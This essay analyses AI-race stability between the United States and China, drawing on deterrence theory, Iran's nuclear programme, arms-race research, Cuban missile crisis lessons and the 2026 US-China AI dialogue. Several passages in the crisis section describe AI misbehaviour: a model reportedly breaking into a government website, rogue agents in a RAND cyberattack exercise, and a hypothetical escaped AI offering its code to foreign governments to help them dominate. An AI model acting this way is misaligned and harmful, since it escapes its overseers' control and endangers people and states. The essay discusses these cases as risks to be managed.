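Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Its nuclear forces now make it fairly secure against invasion. The American lead in soldiers, tanks and warheads has not changed this, and Fearon sees no reason why a lead in AI would. Economic growth also matters less, because a larger economy no longer lets a country conquer a nuclear-armed one.

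Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win through brinkmanship if it cares more.

To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs and destroy them all at about the same time. If a rival had 100 weapons and each attack on one had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, each attack would need about a 99.9% chance of success.

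Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could give its owner a reliable estimate of the odds. The rival could also use decoys or hide more weapons. A cyberattack might disable many weapons at once, which would violate the assumption of independence. Fearon replies that nuclear powers can isolate their control systems more strictly from outside networks, and that the effects would probably be temporary.

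Missile defence has similar weaknesses. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it is concerned about American missile defences. A state facing excellent defences could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, and Fearon points out that governments have failed to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

His argument does not address every fear about AI. He accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. It could also make a disarming strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and he thinks efforts to restore deterrence might create new dangers. His argument would fail if AI could control people's minds reliably and on a large scale, though he considers this fanciful.

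The most important gap in Fearon's argument concerns AI that nobody controls. He says he has no considered view on the danger from artificial agents that act for themselves. Rivals might sabotage an AI project because they fear its owner will lose control, and a nuclear arsenal would not deter a runaway AI. His argument therefore weakens only one of the two motives for MAIM.

### What leaders believe

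Mueller's chapter in the same collection suggests that governments could attack even if Fearon is right about AI. Mueller thinks stability depends less on how close AGI is, or what it would really do, than on what leaders expect of it. A government that wrongly believes its nuclear weapons are about to become useless has the same reason to attack as one that is right. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation driving a state into a disastrous war. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they thought they were about to lose the AI race decisively.

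The beliefs of China's leaders can also reduce the danger of an attack. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. An attack could deprive them of something they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Leaders with a motive for war will attack only if they also decide that force is likely to work and that their losses would be acceptable. Mueller thinks this makes a major war the easiest kind of attack to deter. Covert sabotage is harder to deter, since a threat to retaliate means little to an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. A state that is losing the race might even welcome retaliation in kind, because it has less AI to lose.

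Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats and reassurance, which can interfere with each other. Protecting data centres can alarm a rival, while sharing technology may calm it but also help it attack. Rewards also have a commitment problem, because a state can stop providing them. Mueller advises making benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that neither side has much to gain from breaking the agreement. Similarly, payments keep the peace in the slow version of the model because each one is small and the next is worth waiting for.

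In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. A country that could live with being second would have less reason to fight to be first. These preparations take time, so they would help most if the shift in power were slow.

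Mueller assumed that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s and that armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt it. Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner. Fearon suggests that military power would still lag, since even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. But the lag might not reassure a rival. States launch preventive attacks because they expect an opponent to grow stronger, so the years between a breakthrough and its military use could look like the last chance to act.

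### Iran's nuclear programme

The political scientist Graham Allison, who wrote a well-known study of the Cuban missile crisis, described the confrontation over Iran's nuclear programme as a Cuban missile crisis in slow motion. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. Iran said its programme was peaceful. Israel did not attack Natanz until June 2025, almost 23 years later.

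The slow pace gave other governments time to try other measures. The United Nations imposed sanctions from 2006. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely believed to have been created by the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges. Assassins killed several Iranian scientists. In 2012 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations, and Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the level he had indicated. A 2015 agreement then limited enrichment so tightly that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

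President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Iran gradually began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons. The programme had moved slowly for two decades, but in 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb within a week or two. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

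Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. A ceasefire followed two days later. Netanyahu said that Iran had taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons, but American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

A change in the cost of attacking may explain the timing better than a change in the speed of the programme. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had relied on to retaliate, and had destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Israel had reason to expect Iran to rebuild both. The model can include this if the cost of war varies over time. The right side of the condition becomes

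(1 − δ)(1 + *c*(now) − δ*c*(next)).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and war would cause losses of 2 now but 4 next period. The right side is then −0.06. If *d* stays at 50%, the left side is 0.05, so war follows even though the balance of power has not changed. A brief chance to attack with smaller losses can therefore be as dangerous as a sudden shift in power.

The slow pace had also given Iran time to protect itself. It built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Israel had no bombs that could destroy it. As early as 2011, Israeli leaders worried about a "zone of immunity", a point after which an attack could no longer stop the programme. In a slow race, a country that buries its facilities can create a deadline for any rival considering an attack, and burying a data centre deep enough might have the same effect.

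The Pentagon estimated that the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July, they could no longer verify where the uranium was. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, this made another war more likely, because Iran's rivals now knew less about its programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

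Iran's case is good evidence that a slow programme can still end in a preventive attack, but the slow pace also postponed the war for two decades and made the 2015 agreement possible. Nobody can know whether that agreement would have lasted if the United States had stayed in it. North Korea's programme was slow too, but nobody attacked it, probably because a war there would have been so much more destructive.

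The United States and China are more like North Korea than Iran, because each could answer a major attack with nuclear weapons. But sabotage might briefly become easy. If a government found flaws in a rival's data centres and expected the rival to repair them within weeks, it would have a reason to act at once, even if the race was moving slowly.

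## How a slow race can produce a sudden crisis

A race can go on for years and then set off an acute crisis. Iran's nuclear programme had been public knowledge for almost 23 years when Israel attacked it, and the war that followed lasted twelve days. A race can also make a crisis over something else harder to contain. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether arms races make war more likely.

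### Arms races and war

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that an arms race is most likely to end in war in its early phases. Neither side yet knows how the other will respond, and a state that sees its rival arming may decide to fight before the balance shifts. If the race continues, the two sides get used to each other. Huntington also thought that races to build better weapons were less dangerous than races to build more of them. Building more of the same weapon costs more each year, until one side wants to end the race by force. A new kind of weapon lets a country that was behind start again almost even with its rival, as HMS *Dreadnought* did for Germany.

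The AI race is about four years old and is mostly about quality rather than quantity, so on Huntington's account it should be fairly safe. But if each new kind of weapon starts a new race, it brings back the uncertain early phase. Automated AI research could bring that phase back because no government has had to respond to it before.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested the link between arms races and war on 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending had been rising and multiplied the two rates. A high score was supposed to mean that both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

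Critics objected that Wallace counted a separate war for each pair of opponents, so the First World War supplied several cases, although Germany's war with France and its war with Russia were hardly separate events. Multiplying the two countries' rates of spending growth can also make a buildup by one side look like a race. If one country's spending grows by 30% and the other's by 3%, the product is 90, about the same as when both grow by 9.5%.

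When Diehl (1983) changed the coding and the index in *Arms Races and Escalation*, most of the link between arms races and war disappeared. About 77% of the wars in Diehl's sample had no arms race before them. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, compared the rival measures and sets of disputes and found a significant link between arming and war in every combination. Leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

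| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's index | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's data included only 12 disputes that involved an arms race, too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. Sample also found that in many of the arms races that seemed to have ended peacefully, the countries fought each other within five years.

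A link between arms races and war does not show that arming causes wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998), a reply to Sample, said that the relationship might be direct, indirect or spurious. Suppose that 30% of disputes between bitter rivals become wars, compared with 5% of other disputes, and that arming changes neither rate. If bitter rivals account for 80% of the disputes that follow an arms race but only 15% of the rest, about 25% of the disputes with an arms race will become wars, and about 9% of those without. This is close to Sample's result, even though arming causes no wars in the example.

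Sample's *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998) offers a reason to think that arming does matter. It argues that leaders share a culture of power politics, which changes how they see a dispute when both sides are arming. The two explanations are hard to separate because the countries that fear each other most also tend to arm.

It seems safe to conclude that disputes between countries in an arms race have been roughly three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, though about three in four of these arms-race disputes did not. Whether this pattern applies to an AI race is uncertain, because the studies measured military spending, whereas most AI spending is commercial, and some later evidence suggests that nuclear weapons weaken the link between arms races and war.

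The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistical study of war, thought that the dangerous arms races were those that kept accelerating, and that a fast race could be stable if its growth was slowing down. Later researchers mostly measured how fast countries were arming and ignored whether the pace was increasing, so his idea remains largely untested. The distinction between speed and acceleration may matter more for AI, where the race is accelerating.

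### From race to crisis

A single discovery could turn an AI race into an acute crisis, much as photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba set off the crisis of 1962. A spy or a disaffected employee might reveal that a rival was close to superintelligence. The news would be urgent if leaders believed the rival's lead would soon be permanent.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act. Those who expected AGI to give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

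Better information could make this moment more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which inspections calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but trigger a sprint near the end. A trailing country that learns its rival is about to win may deploy its own AI before it is safe. Suppose the trailing country values winning at 100, being dominated at 0 and an AI disaster at −40, and its unfinished AI has a 30% chance of working and a 70% chance of causing the disaster. Deploying has an expected value of 30 − 28 = 2, which is better than the 0 it gets from being dominated. If the leader offered a share of the benefits worth 10, the trailing country would do better to wait. The paper recommends such sharing, though any promise to share is subject to the commitment problem.

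Governments may also react more calmly. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction and find it hard to imagine a war over apparently harmless activity. AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics during 2026 without causing an international crisis. A government that discovered a rival's lead would probably not treat it as a military threat unless it looked like one.

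The theft of a model could also start a crisis. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax". A theft would normally stay secret, but it would become public if the victim's government announced it or if a rival suddenly had a suspiciously similar model. The victim might then have only days to strike the thief's computers before the copies spread.

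But theft can reduce tension, because a rival that has stolen the best model is no longer behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing rivals' models or disrupting rivals' work. Better security would make a crisis over stolen weights less likely, but it could give these states more reason to attack.

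A cyberattack could cause a crisis even if nobody ordered it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. The news came out in September, on the second day of Xi's state visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the incident was the first to raise the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. China would be more suspicious, and if its power grid failed, the public would know within minutes.

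Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series tested a case like this, in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone. A government would suffer more damage if it waited to find out who was responsible, but if it acted at once, it might retaliate against a country that was also a victim.

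If developers lost control of an AI, both countries would be in danger and have good reason to cooperate. The loss of control would become public when the AI caused visible damage or its developers asked for help. The countries would need to act quickly because software can copy itself, and Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. The company or government responsible might still hide the problem, since admitting it would invite blame and reveal how advanced its AI was.

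The AI might also exploit the race. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagines the AI sending its code and detailed engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promising to help them dominate the world. A government that received such an offer would have to decide quickly whether to accept it or warn its rivals.

Finally, a war could begin over something else, most obviously Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The fighting would be public and urgent even without AI, but the AI race would give both sides more to fight for. It could also make them overconfident. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might expect to win because AI capabilities are so hard to compare. A cyberattack might already have weakened one side without its knowledge.

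The United States and China can misread each other badly even without AI. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Research on arms races is most relevant to this kind of crisis because it studies what happens to a dispute once it has begun. It provides much less evidence about how often an AI race would start a dispute.

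### How fast automated research could go

Each of these crises would leave less time for decisions if AI were advancing faster, and automating AI research could make it advance much faster. Human researchers take decades to train, and good ones are scarce. A company that automated their work could run thousands of copies of its best AI researcher, and each new model would help design a better one.

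Whether this leads to a sudden jump depends on how the time between improvements changes. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in six months. The table shows how long it would take to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

| Each doubling takes | First five doublings | Last five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the one before | 45 months | 111 months |
| The same time | 30 months | 30 months |
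| 20% less | 20 months | 7 months |
| 50% less | 12 months | 11 days |

In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis argues that automated research might move too quickly for a rival to respond. He gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. They reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time for sabotage.

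Both descriptions fit the last row of the table, where the whole process takes about a year but half of the doublings come in the last 11 days. A government that watched from the beginning would have months to act, while one that noticed only after five doublings would have less time than Kennedy did. Hendrycks and Khoja write elsewhere in their essay that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" research reaches machine speed, which fits poorly with their confidence that rivals would have time.

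In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If they are right, there is a substantial chance that the two milestones will come less than a year apart. Forecasts with longer timelines can still imply rapid change. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

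The philosopher David Thorstad makes one of the strongest cases for expecting slower progress in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, since a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part, and notes that enormous increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

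AI research has an obvious bottleneck, because experiments need chips and take time to run. If automation made 80% of the work a hundred times faster and left the other 20% unchanged, research as a whole would speed up by

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8 times.

This is a good reason to doubt that the last stage would take only days, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would take only months, since a year's progress would still take only about 11 weeks. The time horizons of AI models have also been doubling faster recently, which counts against the view that researchers are already running out of easy ideas. But companies have greatly increased their spending on chips and staff, so the trend does not show what automated research could do with a fixed supply of chips.

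On this evidence, a final stage lasting months seems more likely than one lasting days. But a rival could have much less time than that to respond. If automated research took six months to produce superintelligence, and the rival needed five months to detect the research and confirm what it had found, its leaders would have about one month to decide what to do.

### What would return from Cuba

A crisis of this kind would give the AI race the deadline it has lacked, but governments would be less sure of the date than they were in 1962. Analysts then could watch the launch sites in Cuba and estimate when the missiles would be ready. In an AI crisis, governments would have to rely on forecasts that experts now dispute. Two advisers could agree on everything a rival had done so far and still disagree about whether its next major advance was days or years away.

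In a sudden crisis, a president who had left AI to officials and companies would also spend days on it, and would probably rely on a small group of advisers, as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis. This would speed up decisions, but few of the advisers might understand the technology. Kennedy's group also had six days to argue before the public knew about the missiles. If the crisis began with a leak from an AI company, a president might not have that time.

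Governments would also take many decisions away from the companies. The American government acted quickly against Anthropic in June 2026, and it would have a stronger case for using its emergency powers if war seemed possible. The government would still depend on the companies' engineers to carry out its orders. If the crisis concerned an AI that nobody controlled, Washington or Beijing might not be able to keep a promise to stop it.

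An AI crisis would have no equivalent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 25 October 1962 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the United Nations Security Council photographs of the launch sites, which made Soviet denials hard to believe. A photograph of a data centre would prove much less. A spy inside the company might provide better evidence, but a government could not name the spy without losing the source.

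A retreat would be just as hard to confirm. When the Soviet missiles left Cuba in November 1962, they travelled on the open decks of ships, and crews pulled back the covers so that American planes could photograph them. A country that gave way over AI could shut down a data centre, and satellites might detect that it had cooled down. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only a terabyte, so someone could carry out a copy on a pocket-sized drive.

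## Which lessons of crisis history still hold

The best-known advice on getting through a crisis without war comes from Alexander George, a Stanford political scientist who compared crises that ended in fighting with those that did not. His rules assume a short confrontation between governments that command their own forces. Several still suit a slow AI race, but some tactics strategists most admire in the Cuban missile crisis depended on conditions that the race lacks.

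### George's rules

In *Avoiding War* (1991), George argued that leaders in a crisis should:

- keep political control of their armed forces
- build pauses into military operations
- match military moves to diplomacy
- limit those moves to what shows resolve and suits limited aims
- avoid moves that look like the start of a large attack
- show that they would rather negotiate than fight
- leave the opponent a way out that protects its basic interests

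Kennedy followed most of this advice in October 1962. Before his speech on 22 October, he had the Pentagon remind the crews of American nuclear missiles in Turkey not to fire without his order, even if the Soviets attacked them. The navy let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, through the blockade on 25 October. The next day it boarded its first ship, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. This showed that the blockade was real without humiliating Moscow. Kennedy also kept his demands narrow: he wanted the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but did not make the fall of Fidel Castro a condition.

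The American armed forces were worse at avoiding alarming moves. When the nuclear bomber force moved to one step below readiness for war on 24 October, its commander, General Thomas Power, addressed his officers over an uncoded channel that the Soviets could hear. He seems to have done this on his own initiative.

Political control is the hardest of these rules to follow in the AI race because companies do most of the development. A president would need a law or a firm agreement with the labs before promising Beijing that the labs would slow down.

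Pauses also work differently in an AI race. Each time Washington paused during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev had the next move, and Washington could watch what he did. AI developers do not take turns, so if one stops for a month, the others keep working. A pause therefore calms the race only if rivals pause together.

Matching a government's actions to its diplomacy should be easier over years than over days, but its departments have to work together. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies while the two leaders were agreeing on limits to military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had also spoken of differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions, though he played the differences down in an interview (Reuters, *Trump, Xi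 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such conflicts leave Chinese officials to guess which department speaks for the president.

Kennedy's limited aims helped him because Khrushchev could agree to them. Officials who say America must win the AI race are asking for something China cannot agree to without accepting defeat. Both governments could share the aim of keeping AI under human control, and both have endorsed some version of it.

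The rule against alarming moves fits a slow race well, since nobody has to be ready to attack tomorrow. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would lose this advantage, because a state that wanted to be able to sabotage a rival's data centres at short notice would need constant access to their networks. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained similar access to the networks of energy, water and transport companies, and had kept it in some for at least five years. The agencies concluded the hackers were preparing for sabotage, because the targets had little value for ordinary spying.

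Rivals in a long race can easily show that they want to negotiate. Trump and Xi, for example, met three times in 2026. Giving the other side a way out is harder. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba from invasion, but a country that slowed its AI development would want a share of the benefits for years afterwards, and it would have to trust a stronger rival to keep providing it.

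George recognised that his rules can conflict with a leader's other goal of protecting the interests at stake. Every pause Kennedy allowed also gave Soviet crews more time to finish the launch sites.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

A driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing away the steering wheel, provided the other driver sees it in time. Kennedy tried something similar in September 1962, when he warned publicly that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen later said that Kennedy had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets did not intend to go. Sorensen suggested that if Washington had known forty missiles were on their way, it might have announced that it would not tolerate a hundred.

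Khrushchev had already made his decision, and the ships were at sea, when Kennedy warned against putting missiles in Cuba. The warning came too late to keep the missiles out, but it made them much harder for Kennedy to accept once they arrived. Each leader had committed himself before learning what the other had done.

A government could use a long-term spending law, or contracts too expensive to break, to commit itself to racing. Whether this would make a rival give way depends on which game they are playing. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, the rival accelerates anyway, and the committed country gets a payoff of 50 instead of the 60 from mutual restraint.

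Commitment pays off only in the version of the game that is chicken, where a second reckless project adds so much danger that the rival would rather hold back. The committed country then gets a payoff of 66. The tactic therefore works only if the rival believes that two fast projects are much more dangerous than one, and developers disagree about whether even one is dangerous.

A driver in a game of chicken also has to stay committed for only a few seconds, while a government would have to stick to its AI policy for years, through elections and changes of mind. American chip policy, for example, has changed quickly. Promises of restraint can be reversed too, since the leading American labs' policies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do.

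Rivals might do better to commit in advance to how they will respond to cheating. Congress could, for example, pass the waiting period that Amodei proposes, and provide that it lapses if inspectors find Chinese companies breaking a matching rule. Restraint depends on how quickly cheating is answered, and this would shorten the delay. It would also make a false alarm more dangerous, because one mistaken report could restart the race.

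### A reputation for resolve

Kennedy told Americans on 22 October 1962 that the 1930s had taught a clear lesson: aggression leads to war if nobody challenges it. He also worried that Khrushchev thought him weak after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Many leaders have reasoned the same way and fought over places of little value in themselves because they feared that retreat would invite further challenges.

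Khrushchev's record casts doubt on the idea that retreating destroys a leader's credibility. He gave the Western powers deadlines over West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 and let both pass. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press found that American officials nonetheless took his threats more seriously as the years went by, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. Press concluded that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the opponent's present power and interests.

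In statistical work published in 2015, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down did face more challenges afterwards. The two findings may be compatible, because a government might consider reputation when deciding whom to challenge, then pay more attention to power and stakes once a crisis has begun.

Reputations for resolve come from tests that outsiders can recognise, and the AI race has few of these. When a company delays a model by six weeks, outsiders can't easily tell whether it gave way to anyone. Mutual restraint also requires more than resolve, because each side must believe both that the other will respond to cheating and that it will stop when its rival stops. A reputation for keeping agreements matters more for the second belief, and rivals have more chances to earn one over several years than in the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis.

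Neither the United States nor China has a strong record of keeping its commitments. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and that same year American officials accused China of breaking Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets by hacking.

### The secret missile trade

On 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be gone in four or five months, but that this could not be part of a public deal. Khrushchev tried to put the bargain in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. Fewer than ten people in Washington knew of the offer, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. The Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

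The trade gave Khrushchev something he wanted, and keeping it secret let Kennedy avoid the charge that he had traded away an ally's defences. The secrecy also misled later officials, many of whom believed for years that firmness alone had made Khrushchev retreat. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had hidden how explicit the trade was when he edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis.

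The United States gave up little by agreeing to remove its Jupiter missiles, because they were out of date and a submarine in the Mediterranean could replace them. A handful of people could deliver this concession, and the Soviets could check that the missiles were gone.

A secret agreement to slow AI development would fail the second of these conditions. Thousands of employees would notice that their company had stopped training large models, and some of them already talk to reporters about unreleased systems. A publicly traded company would also struggle to hide a long delay to its main product from investors.

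A government can still make quiet concessions on matters it controls directly. Washington could drop a planned export restriction, for instance, although Beijing would have to take its word that the restriction had been planned.

### Counting the missiles out of Cuba

The Americans had to be able to see that Khrushchev was keeping his side of the bargain. He agreed to let the United Nations inspect the dismantled sites, but Castro refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans counted the missiles at sea. They counted 42, the number the Soviets had given them. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev agreed to remove a group of bombers too.

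Even this check missed about a hundred nuclear warheads that the Soviets had also brought for shorter-range weapons. American intelligence had not found them, and the last of them left in December. Robert McNamara, who was defence secretary in 1962, learned about them at a conference in Havana thirty years later.

The United States could check that the Soviet Union had withdrawn its missiles from Cuba because the ones Kennedy cared most about, those that could reach American cities, were too big to hide on a ship. Sending them back would have taken weeks, and spy planes would probably have seen them. AI chips share some of these features. Inspectors could count the chips in a disused data centre, and a country that had handed them over could not replace them quickly. A trained model has none of these features, because its owner can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy. Rivals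 could therefore check a promise to stop training new models much better than a promise to give up an existing one.

### The hotline

Slow communication made the Cuban crisis more dangerous. A long letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October took most of the day to reach Washington. When Dobrynin wanted to send a coded telegram to Moscow, his embassy called Western Union, which sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect it. On 28 October Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time.

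In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line, which used teleprinters so that each side had time to translate and think. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American planes heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet vessels following the American fleet could check this.

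A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American officials tend to see these lines as a safety measure that both sides need most when relations are bad, while Beijing has treated them partly as a sign of good relations, which it can withdraw.

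### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China have now agreed to build a channel for AI incidents before having a serious crisis over AI. Earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, did not go well. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to want the dialogue to help stabilise the whole relationship, whereas Washington wanted to manage particular security risks. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden did agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

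Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that the talks planned for September would be the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are only a few sentences long.

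In remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models. He said the governments also planned to share their methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no starting date and did not explain how alerts would work.

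Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's official account from its embassy in Sierra Leone, records an agreement to write an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. It does not mention the incident channel or whether the next round of the dialogue took place. The same day, Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

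| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next round** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed in September and still in development on 11 November | Agreed in September but absent from the account of the 19 November meeting |
| **Human control** | Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi says AI must always be under human control; the November account does not mention military uses |

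The military agreement would go further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in a single interview, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then described the new agreement as covering "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first rule but not the second.

The channel has no definition of an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found no indication in the September announcement of how serious an incident would have to be to qualify, or of what each government would tell the other. A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. The public heard about the OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government website about three months after it happened. Unless companies have to report such incidents to their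 own governments quickly, the information governments share through the channel will be out of date.

It is also unclear who would answer. According to Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, the channel is for now an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this as an advantage, because the trade teams meet often and their contacts have been fairly stable. But neither man is an AI expert, and a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds.

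Yang mainly objects that the hotline is a poor model for most AI risks. A few states own all the nuclear weapons, and each weapon has a chain of command. AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, it is not obvious that Beijing would know, or that either government would consider the attack a matter for the channel.

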